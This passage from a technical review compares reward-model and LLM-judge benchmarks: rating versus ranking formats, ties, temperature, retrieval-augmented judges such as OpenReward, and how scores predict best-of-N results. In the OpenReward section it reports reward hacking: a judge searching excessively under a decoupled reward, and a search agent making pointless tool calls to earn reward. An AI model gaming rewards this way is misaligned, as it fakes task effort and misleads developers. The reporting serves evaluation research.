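This rule can push a judge below the usual chance level. A judge that gave every response a 7, 8 or 9 at random would put the chosen response alone at the top on only 11% of items:

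1/3 × (2/3)³ + 1/3 × (1/3)³ = 11%

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9.3% on question answering therefore doesn't mean that it judges worse than a scorer that gives random ratings to many decimal places, which would get 25%. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, so random ratings average 25% however coarse the scale is.

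A finer rating scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the pairs tied. The judges in DeepResearch RewardBench also tended to give a few round numbers, most often 80 and 85. Liu and colleagues found that rating the benchmark's reports separately lowered accuracy by an average of 25 points on pairs and 28 on sets of four.

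A tie might mean that the judge sees no difference, but often it doesn't. Landesberg gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs to compare directly, with a tie as one of the permitted answers. It declared a tie on 3.9% of them, whereas its ratings had tied on 59.8%. For 3,662 pairs, the ratings tied although the reference scores favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It could evidently detect many differences that its ratings had hidden. (The reference scores came with the dataset, and Landesberg didn't check them independently.)

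Ratings can make the stronger of two judges look weaker. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the models Flash and Flash-Lite judged descriptions from a reinforcement learning task. Flash was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at rating. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs tied, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them.

Averaging several ratings per response breaks most ties. In tests by Lail and Markham, averaging eight ratings raised GPT-5.4's score on RewardBench 2 from 71.7% to 81.5%. Its accuracy on items without a tie fell from about 90% to 85%, because the judge now chose an answer on many difficult, previously tied items and got some of them wrong. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 mini rising 14 points and GPT-5.4 nano 19. Three ratings were enough for most of the gain.

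Some judges can't use an unfamiliar format at all. Huang and colleagues also used the four parts of the benchmark that have best-of-four items to test models trained specifically to judge.

| Judge | Rating: score | Rating: invalid outputs | Selection: score | Selection: invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | 37.1% | 46.7% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 71.2% | 57.3% | 7.9% |
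| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 73.9% | 25.1% | 68.8% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the invalid outputs to training that fitted these models too closely to pairs. Selene's score more than doubled in the format it could follow. Skywork-Critic failed to give a valid answer around 70% of the time in both formats, so its scores are poor evidence of how well it judges long responses.

### How the number of reports changes the ranking of judges

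DeepResearch RewardBench contains pairs of research reports and sets of three and four. For the larger sets, Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge could pick the best report and whether it could rank them all correctly.

| Judge | Pairs | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
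| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 80.6% | 83.3% | 70.3% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (classifier) | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |

GPT-4.1 ranks first on pairs but last in this table when there are three reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash rises from third to first.

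The pairs and the sets of three contain different comparisons, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of the number of reports. The Llama classifier scores each report separately, so adding a report doesn't change the other scores, but it adds another chance for a worse report to outscore the best one. Based on the classifier's 66% on pairs, the Bradley-Terry estimate for three reports is about 50%. It gets 70%, so the sets of three must be easier for it in some other way. GPT-4.1 scored 32 points lower on the same sets of three than on pairs.

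Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of candidates makes generative judges less certain and makes it harder for them to process the long input. This may explain GPT-4.1's drop, but Gemini and the two Qwen models read the same reports and did at least as well with three candidates as with two. A developer can't assume that the best judge of pairs will also be the best judge of larger sets.

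The results for sets of four are much less certain, because there are only 33 of them. If a judge's true accuracy is p, its score on n items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 33 sets and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 33), or about 7 points, and the margin of error is about twice that. Each set counts for three points, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking's nine-point lead over Qwen3-235B-Instruct at picking the best of four amounts to a difference of only three sets. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 250 sets.

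Picking the best report and ordering the rest also seem to be partly separate skills. Gemini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct each picked the best of four reports in 26 sets. Qwen ordered the other three correctly in 20 of those sets, and Gemini in 10. Random guessing would order them correctly in about four of the 26. (Gemini's percentages fit 32 sets, so one result is probably missing.)

### When two responses are equally good

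The annotators for LFQA-E could declare a tie when two responses were equally good, and Fan and colleagues gave the language models they tested the same option. GPT-4o recognised the most ties, but only 9.2% of those in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 recognised 1.8% of the English ties. Language models thus produce too many ties when they rate responses and too few when they compare them, so neither format reliably shows when two responses are equally good.

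Judges lose little accuracy by missing these ties, because there are few of them. Removing the tied pairs raised the scores of the two Skywork classifiers, which almost never tie, by an amount that implies ties make up about 4% of the English pairs and 8% of the Chinese ones. GPT-4o's English score rose from 61.7% to 66.3%, although dropping 4% of the pairs could have raised it to 64% at most. Fan and colleagues reran the judges for this comparison. If they also removed the tie option, that could explain the extra gain, because GPT-4o could no longer lose items by declaring a tie where the annotators had a preference.

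Giving ties more weight can reverse a ranking. The Qwen2.5 version of RM-R1 scores higher than GPT-4o on English accuracy (64.9% vs. 61.7%) but lower on macro-F1 (36.4 vs. 46.4), which gives ties as much weight as wins for either response.

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 contains 102 prompts with several equally right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. One part of the score depends on whether the reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The other part compares the gap between right and wrong answers with the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers, which should be smaller.

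In the invented example below, two reward models score four answers. The table also gives the training signal that group relative policy optimization would calculate from those scores.

| Answer | Model A: score | Model A: signal | Model B: score | Model B: signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | +1.04 | 5.0 | +1.63 |
| Green | 2.6 | +0.45 | 3.0 | −0.06 |
| Violet | 2.4 | +0.15 | 2.4 | −0.57 |
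| Brown (wrong) | 1.2 | −1.64 | 1.9 | −1.00 |

Both models score all the right answers above brown, so an ordinary accuracy test would give them the same result. Model A passes the margin test, with a gap of 1.2 between violet and brown and a spread of 0.6 among the right answers. Model B fails, with a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 2.6. Training on Model B's scores would make the policy model less likely to answer "violet", which is correct, and would push it towards always answering "red".

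Reward models that do well on other tests can do poorly on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2 3B scores 96.0% on Focus, where the wrong answers stray from the question, but 67.7% on Ties. Coarse ratings can help on Ties, because a judge that gives every right answer a 9 has zero spread among those answers' scores. Ties has only 102 prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points. But it makes up a sixth of the RewardBench 2 average, so each prompt counts nearly five times as much as a Factuality item.

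### Order and temperature

The order of the responses can change a judge's verdict. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the research reports, the scores of generative judges changed by up to seven points.

Rating responses one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the criteria in a rubric may also affect the ratings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), using one fixed order instead of a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked response in 21 to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Averaging over several orders reduces the effect of any single order but requires more calls to the judge.

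Fan and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 1 and at 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token.

| Judge | English: temperature 1 | English: temperature 0 | Chinese: temperature 1 | Chinese: temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 56.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 63.1% | 53.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.9% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 53.5% | 30.7% | 50.4% |
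| o1-mini | 62.9% | 56.2% | 58.9% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.6% | 2.7% | 57.8% | 45.3% |

They conclude that removing randomness by setting the temperature to 0 helps ordinary language models and hurts reasoning models. The evidence for the benefit is weak, since Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o gained about a point in English but lost accuracy in Chinese. The harm to the two reasoning models is much clearer, possibly because they got stuck repeating text. An evaluator who set every judge's temperature to 0 for consistency would rank o1-mini last in Chinese, although it ranks first in this group at a temperature of 1.

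A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that changed between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from tiny numerical differences in how the provider runs the model. The test had just 29 questions, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that temperature isn't the only cause of instability. On its harder set, an instability score for Qwen3-4B's pairwise verdicts stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9.

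Taking the majority verdict of several runs seems to work better than turning sampling off. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than a typical single run, while turning sampling off lowered accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority verdict was more accurate than even the best of the three runs.

### Which format suits which use

For best-of-N sampling, the most relevant test is picking the best of several responses to the same prompt, preferably all from one policy model, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. A correlation between ratings and quality across a whole dataset can mislead, because a judge can also raise it by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. In Landesberg's main test, with four responses per prompt, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but 0.27 among responses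 to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 rated highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

Direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement on Landesberg's pairs, while ratings of the same pairs achieved 21%. The gains were less consistent with four responses and a limited number of comparisons. The number of comparisons also becomes a problem as N grows. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120, although a knockout tournament takes only 15.

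Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, so full rankings and the Ties subset are more informative than a test that checks only the top choice. If a judge gives every response in a group an 8, the policy model learns nothing from that group. Developers who plan to use a generative judge's ratings as rewards should therefore look at its rating score and how often it ties, not its selection score. The RewardBench 2 leaderboard shows the better of the two scores, which may come from the format the developer won't use.

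Pairwise accuracy suits developers who need preference pairs for DPO, provided they show the judge each pair in both orders. The judge can be less accurate when comparing two language models over thousands of prompts, because random mistakes on individual prompts tend to cancel out.

In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues recommend scoring responses separately when each one needs a specific score. For example, a developer might want to discard every response below a certain quality. A score of 8 then has to mean the same quality for an answer about the Suez Canal as for a poem. Pairwise and best-of-four tests can't show whether it does, because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

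## Giving the reward model documents or search tools

A reward model that never learned when the Suez Canal opened can still judge two answers about the date if the prompt includes an encyclopedia article on the canal or the model can search for one. Most of the benchmarks described so far test what the model learned in training. LFQA-E and parts of LongJudgeBench add reference material but don't let the model search.

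What a benchmark has to contain depends on where the judge gets its facts.

| Source of facts | What the benchmark needs | What a wrong verdict can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A prompt and responses | The judge lacks the fact or gives it too little weight |
| Supplied documents | The documents, and a rule for cases where they are false, incomplete or contradictory | The judge misread the documents or ignored them |
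| Its own searches | A fixed collection to search, or a dated record of the results | The judge searched badly, found a bad page or misread a good one |

Live web searches make scores hard to reproduce, because pages change and some may later contain the benchmark's answers. A fixed collection of documents avoids both problems but goes out of date.

### How much a source document helps

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges the same texts with and without their sources. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant found three passages and replied that they didn't settle the question. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The false claim was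 about what the passages contained, so the judge couldn't have caught it from knowledge of building costs alone.

On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled by whether a source supports them, three judges scored 57 to 59% without the source and 78 to 80% with it. The scores weight supported and unsupported claims equally, so guessing gets 50%. Seeing the source made a bigger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Part of the improvement follows from the task, since a judge can't reliably tell whether a source supports a claim without seeing the source.

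### Benchmarks that supply the documents

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, built the first benchmark for reward models in retrieval-augmented generation. Its 1,485 pairs combine questions from 18 datasets, documents from six search methods and responses from 24 language models. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, it tests four situations:

- The answer depends on combining several documents.
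- The response has to cite the right source for each sentence.
- The documents don't contain the answer, so the model should abstain.
- The documents contain conflicting information.

Four commercial language models rated the responses, and Jin and colleagues dropped the responses with inconsistent ratings. The remaining labels correlated with human judgments at 0.84. The best of 45 reward models, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, scored 78.3% overall but only 68.1% on citations. GPT-4o scored 69.2% overall. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

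ContextualJudgeBench (2025) has 2,000 response pairs. In the "answerable" pairs, the documents contain the answer and the rejected response is a refusal. In the "unanswerable" pairs, the documents lack the answer and the chosen response is the refusal. Scoring is the same as in JudgeBench, so a generative judge that guesses gets 25% and a classifier that guesses gets 50%. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark to compare its own classifiers with existing judges.

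| Judge | Type | Answerable | Unanswerable | Faithfulness, questions | Conciseness, questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGferee, Mistral-Small 24B | Classifier | 92.4% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| RAGferee, Qwen2.5 7B | Classifier | 92.8% | 66.4% | 85.2% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Classifier | 88.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 43.5% | 59.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Classifier | 92.8% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 52.5% | 59.4% |
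| o1 | Generative | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| SFRJudge 70B | Generative | 87.6% | 32.4% | 60.8% | 44.7% | 51.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier preferred an answer to a refusal in 93% of the answerable pairs and 92% of the unanswerable ones, so its choice barely depended on whether the documents contained the answer. A policy model trained on its scores would learn to answer every time, even when the search had found nothing useful.

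Coman and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers generally do better than generative judges, but this result comes from their different guessing levels. By the formulas used earlier for JudgeBench, o1 identifies the better response without guessing in about 40% of pairs, the larger Skywork classifier in 19%, and the best RAGferee classifier in 50%. These estimates are rough because several judges do worse than guessing on some parts.

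The RAGferee classifiers were trained on only 4,000 pairs, which Coman and colleagues made from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with web passages. In most pairs, the chosen answer addresses the question and agrees with the documents, while the rejected one fails at one of these. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lack a passage needed for the answer, and the chosen response states this. Leaving the documents out of training lowered overall accuracy by 16 to 20 points, to between 52 and 57%, so a classifier could learn little from the wording of the answers alone. The benchmark also comes from a different research group, so the high scores aren't simply the result of testing the classifiers on their own kind of data.

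*OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested eight classifiers on 1,500 pairs of responses. The tasks were answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising news articles. The classifiers had scored 89 to 94% on RewardBench but scored only 73 to 78% on these pairs. The classifier with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest score on these pairs.

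Zhang and colleagues then trained a classifier on 33,000 similar pairs, which scored 85.9%. OpenAI's o3 chose the labels for both sets. On a sample, the majority vote of three annotators who had studied journalism agreed with o3 81% of the time. The new classifier therefore matches o3 more often than the annotators' majority vote did, and some of its lead over the other classifiers probably comes from learning patterns specific to o3's labels.

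### When the documents are as long as a novel

A judge given a long document also has to find the relevant passage. *LongRM* presents Long-RewardBench, which tests this with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The responses can be short, so it measures something different from Long-form RewardBench, despite the similar names.

The benchmark has 1,900 items according to the table that breaks them down by task, though the text also gives a total of 2,200. The 1,900 items are 1,000 pairs of responses and 900 rankings of two to four responses, covering seven tasks that include question answering, summaries, code and citations. The researchers used automatic measures, such as word overlap with a known answer, to determine which response is better. To get worse responses, they removed passages that a model needed, cut off part of a document, or added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text.

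The next table gives accuracy on pairs at different context lengths. The last two rows show Qwen3-8B before and after the researchers trained it to judge with long contexts.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
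| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

The finding that strong reward models drop below 50% beyond 4,000 tokens comes from a preliminary test of four judges on two tasks. It doesn't hold for every judge, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did best at the greatest length. The mix of tasks also changes with length, so a rise or fall across a row isn't due to length alone. For example, citation items are common at 16,000 tokens but absent at 128,000.

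Scores far below 50% mostly mean that the judge failed to give a usable verdict. Gemma 2 can read only about 8,000 tokens, which explains its zeros. Judges also stopped following the required output format when the input was long, and some wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict. The large gain from training Qwen3-8B therefore comes partly from better instruction following.

(The overall averages are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 40.9%, and the paper gives 37.5% as the chance level. That figure assumes that a ranking counts only if the whole order is right. But the paper defines its metric as the share of responses in the right place, for which guessing would average about 43%.)

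### Faithfulness to a document and truth

If a search finds a page that wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1871, a response that gives the correct year, 1869, is unfaithful to the page, while one that repeats 1871 is faithful but false.

OpenGenAlign's labelling rules require responses to follow the documents, even where these contradict what the model learned in training. In RAG-RewardBench's pairs on conflicting information, GPT-4o wrote documents with false facts, and the chosen response gives the correct answer anyway. A reward model that always preferred the response that matched the documents could do well on OpenGenAlign and badly on these pairs.

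The right rule depends on what the policy model is for. A tool that summarises contracts should report a contract's terms as written, even if one of them rests on a mistake. A medical assistant shouldn't repeat a wrong dosage just because it appeared in the top search result. A developer therefore needs to check which rule a benchmark follows before using its scores.

An answer can also be true but poorly supported. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed an automatic check for correctness, but in 85 (33%) the sources cited for the main claim were not independent, as when three websites copy the same news agency report. Another 32 answers overlooked a contradiction between the documents.

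CSEG-Bench (Zhao et al., October 2026) has 1,160 items, each with a question, a fixed pool of documents and an answer with citations. The judge applies up to six checks in order. The first three are whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those sources have separate origins. The other three apply only if the sources conflict, and are whether the answer acknowledges the conflict, identifies which source supports which side, and weighs them sensibly. The label is the number of the first check the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all.

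Zhao and colleagues say that this measures grounding, not factual correctness. The judge compares the answer only with the pool of documents, so the same sentence can be well grounded in one pool and unsupported by another. If two independent websites both gave 1871 as the date, an answer that cited them could get full marks whether or not the date was right.

### How OpenReward searches before it judges

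The judges in these benchmarks don't choose what to read. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, trained one that does. OpenReward, called OpenRM in the first version of the paper, is a generative reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It judges a pair as follows:

1. It reads the question and both responses and starts to reason about which is better.
2. If it wants evidence, it writes a search query and chooses where to send it: a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers, or the medical database PubMed.
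3. A program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model is reading.
4. The model continues reasoning and can search again. Its instructions tell it to stop after two failed attempts.
5. It ends with "A" or "B".

Training uses group relative policy optimization, with five attempts at each pair. The reward for an attempt is

reward = verdict + 0.5 × tool choice, if the verdict is right

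and 0 if the verdict is wrong. A right verdict is worth 1, and the tool choice is worth 1 if the model picked an appropriate search tool and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues also tested a decoupled version, which rewards the tool choice whether or not the verdict is right.

| Verdict | Tool choice | OpenReward's reward | Decoupled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
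| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

With the decoupled reward, the model searched far too much in both training and testing, which Hu and colleagues call reward hacking. This can happen when all five attempts at a hard pair reach the wrong verdict. OpenReward's usual rule then gives each attempt 0, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The decoupled rule gives 0.5 to the attempts that picked the right tool, so training makes searching more likely even though it never led to a right verdict.

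When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the model avoided searching and its accuracy dropped. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no significant difference.

Even the version that requires a correct verdict doesn't check whether the search results affected it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a similar gap in training a search agent. The agent gets a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls, but it can make two pointless calls and then answer from memory. The reward can't detect this, so the developers look for such cases in the agent's logs.

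An example from Hu and colleagues shows what this might look like in a judge. OpenReward compares two responses about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It first judges Answer A to be more detailed, then searches Wikipedia and finds material on Slavic influences that is consistent with Answer A. It then picks A for being more detailed, a judgment it had made before the search.

### How the test pairs are made, and the scores

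Hu and colleagues built their training and test pairs without annotators. A language model writes a question that can be answered from a document. A model then answers the question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document becomes the chosen response, and the other becomes the rejected one. This produced 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Of the test pairs, 500 come from Wikipedia, 500 from scientific papers and 1,000 from medicine. The test responses average about 600 words or tokens (the paper doesn't specify the unit) and are several times shorter than those in Long-form RewardBench.

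| Judge | Average accuracy without tools | Average accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 49.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1, trained on the same 27,000 pairs | 68.0% | – |
| OpenReward 7B | – | 91.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude used FacTool, an existing fact-checking toolkit, without being trained to judge with it. Search raised GPT-4o's score by nine points and Claude's by five. OpenReward, a much smaller model, beat both by 28 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its training in tool use, but it had also trained on pairs made the same way as those in the test.

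### What these pairs measure

DeepSeek-V3.1 was right on only 33% of the medical pairs. Missing knowledge alone would leave even the weakest judge at about 50%, and with 1,000 pairs the margin of error is only about three points. Something about the responses written without the document must therefore consistently bias DeepSeek-V3.1 toward them.

DeepSeek-V3.1 may prefer breadth. A model that answers from memory can cover a subject in whatever way reads best, while one given a document tends to keep to it. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.1 is judging by the wrong qualities. Some of the labels could also be wrong. The method assumes that access to the document always produces a better answer, but a strong model may already know the subject well, and a narrow document may make its answer worse. Doctors could settle this by judging a hundred of the medical pairs without knowing which response had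 used the document.

RM-R1's score suggests that a judge can partly work out the labels from the text. RM-R1 had no search tools, but after training on the same pairs it beat GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which had them. Training on 27,000 pairs is unlikely to have taught a 7-billion-parameter model the facts in a different set of documents. More likely, it learned to recognise what an answer written from a document looks like.

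A sample pair in the paper's appendix contains clues of this kind. The question is about a method for classifying French literature by genre. One answer opens by saying that the provided information doesn't discuss the topic and that it will answer from its own knowledge. The other begins with the DEFT 2014 challenge, a competition that the question doesn't mention. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can guess which answer was written with the document. If many pairs contain such clues, a reward model can score well without checking any facts.

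OpenReward's searches may also find the document that the chosen response was based on, since the questions come from the same kinds of sources that it searches. It then only has to pick the response that more closely resembles the document, which is similar to what LFQA-E tests with its reference answers. But two responses from a policy model usually aren't based on such a document, so the judge has to check their claims against pages that neither response was based on.

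These objections don't explain the whole result. RM-R1 and OpenReward were trained on the same pairs and have base models of the same size, yet OpenReward scored 23 points higher. Both could use clues in the wording, so searching probably accounts for much of the difference, although their training methods also differed.

OpenReward also did better than RM-R1 on UltraFeedback, an older preference dataset that Hu and colleagues didn't make, scoring 75.2% to RM-R1's 68.9%. This lead is much smaller than the one on Hu and colleagues' own pairs, but neither the document clues nor the source documents can explain it. OpenReward improved less on RewardBench than on the other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues point out that the training data of RM-R1 and another competitor overlap heavily with the RewardBench items, which would raise those models' scores.

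Three volunteers with a background in language processing scored the models' judgments on 150 cases, using a scale from 1 to 3. For factual accuracy, OpenReward averaged 2.83, DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47 and RM-R1 1.73. These scores are useful evidence because they don't depend on the automatic labels, although 90 of the cases came from the new test sets. The paper also describes the scoring inconsistently, in one place as rating whether the selected response was more accurate and in another as rating whether the judgment itself contained false statements.

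Two experiments would show how much OpenReward depends on evidence. The first would replace its search results with pages on unrelated subjects. If its accuracy stayed far above 50%, it would be judging largely by the wording of the responses. The second would remove the source documents from the collections it searches, to test how well it can check claims without them.

### Judges that search only when unsure

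Badshah and colleagues tested a judge that gives a verdict from memory if it is confident enough. Otherwise it reads the top three results of a web search and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. They measured confidence by the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible verdicts.

The judge's confidence thresholds are set using answers already marked right or wrong. The aim is to have the judge accept as many verdicts as possible while its error rate stays below a chosen limit with 95% confidence. Suppose the limit is 20%. If 28 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the error rate is 14% and the upper confidence bound is about 19%, so the thresholds pass. If 7 of 50 are wrong, the error rate is the same but the bound is about 25%, so the thresholds fail.

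The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave a verdict with a limit of 20%, on four sets of factual questions. The model judged its own answers and those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Questions | Own answers: memory only | Own answers: search allowed | Llama's answers: memory only | Llama's answers: search allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
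| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Search let the judge rule on many more answers, but in all four sets the gain was smaller for Llama's answers than for the judge's own. On TriviaQA, the gain was smaller partly because the judge could already rule on 82% of Llama's answers from memory. With a limit of 5%, none of the four judges in the study ruled on more than 21% of the answers in any set.

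A benchmark for such judges has to report both the error rate and the share of answers judged, because a judge can lower its error rate by abstaining more. All the questions in this study have short answers, such as a name or a date. A long response can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, so a single true-or-false verdict with one confidence level doesn't describe it well.

### The errors and costs that retrieval adds

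Giving a judge documents or search results can make its judgments worse. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, search results made the judge less certain in 14 to 29% of cases. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the real source with a plausible but wrong document, the number of errors the judge wrongly reported rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Mixing the real source with ten irrelevant documents made the judge miss slightly more errors.

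Even a correct reference can mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues judged news summaries, access to the article improved precision, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Two good summaries can cover different points, so a judge that compares them may treat a harmless difference as an error. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

A small experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that web search made results worse on average, in this case four language models' estimates of numbers such as salaries and health statistics. Claude Sonnet's median error more than doubled, while GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve. Estimating a number differs from judging a response, but the result is a reason to test each judge with and without search before assuming that search helps.

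Search results also change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months and found that many of the top three pages had changed. The judge's error rate and the share of answers it judged hardly changed, so the new pages were apparently about as useful as the old ones. That may not hold for questions about recent events.

Judging with documents also takes more computation. A classifier only has to process the extra text, but a generative judge may also produce thousands of tokens. Zhao and colleagues report how many tokens each judge produced per judgment on CSEG-Bench. The label has seven possible values, so random guessing is right about 14% of the time.

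| Judge | Right label | Tokens written per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum effort | 86.6% | 13,437 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for this task | 83.9% | 2,105 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum effort | 76.0% | 6,939 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 52.9% | 3,763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 41.6% | 23,860 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.3% | 3,725 |

In a training run with eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts, GLM-5.3-Flash would write almost 11 billion tokens of judgments, and the trained Qwen model about 1.7 billion. Qwen is also 80 times smaller, so each token takes much less compute. Qwen's training items, like OpenReward's, were made the same way as the test items, so its lead over larger models might shrink on other data. Writing more doesn't always help, since GPT-OSS-20B lost 11 points when it wrote six times as much.

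Developers can cut the cost by giving the judge less to read or by having it search only when necessary. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the 11% of a source most relevant to the claims caught 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. With the error limit at 20%, the largest judge in Badshah and colleagues' study decided about 45% of the TriviaQA answers without searching, but it needed to search much more often on the harder questions.

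## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well and those of reinforcement learning much less well. One likely reason is that the policy model changes during reinforcement learning and may start to write responses unlike any in the benchmark.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and their average results when used to choose among answers. They used 113 reward models and questions from seven existing tests of mathematics, code, reasoning, instruction following, chat and factual recall. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet been through preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question. Each reward model picked one, and only the picked answers were scored.

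The correlation is this high partly because the reward models vary widely in quality. It is about 0.9 across the 17 models for which Malik and colleagues list individual results, but falls to about 0.65 without the three weakest, which were trained on deliberately reversed labels. The benchmark score is therefore more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for ranking good ones.

Factuality was the part of RewardBench 2 that best predicted the average result. However, the benchmark predicted results less well on PopQA, the only one of the seven tests that directly measures factual recall. Malik and colleagues point out that PopQA results also correlate less with the other six tests. One possible reason is that PopQA includes many obscure subjects. If the policy model hasn't learned a fact, all 16 answers may be wrong, and then even a perfect reward model can't select a correct one.

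Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policy models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to a policy model that often fails at the task. A developer with a stronger model would need harder questions to test whether the benchmark still predicts results.

### Seventeen training runs

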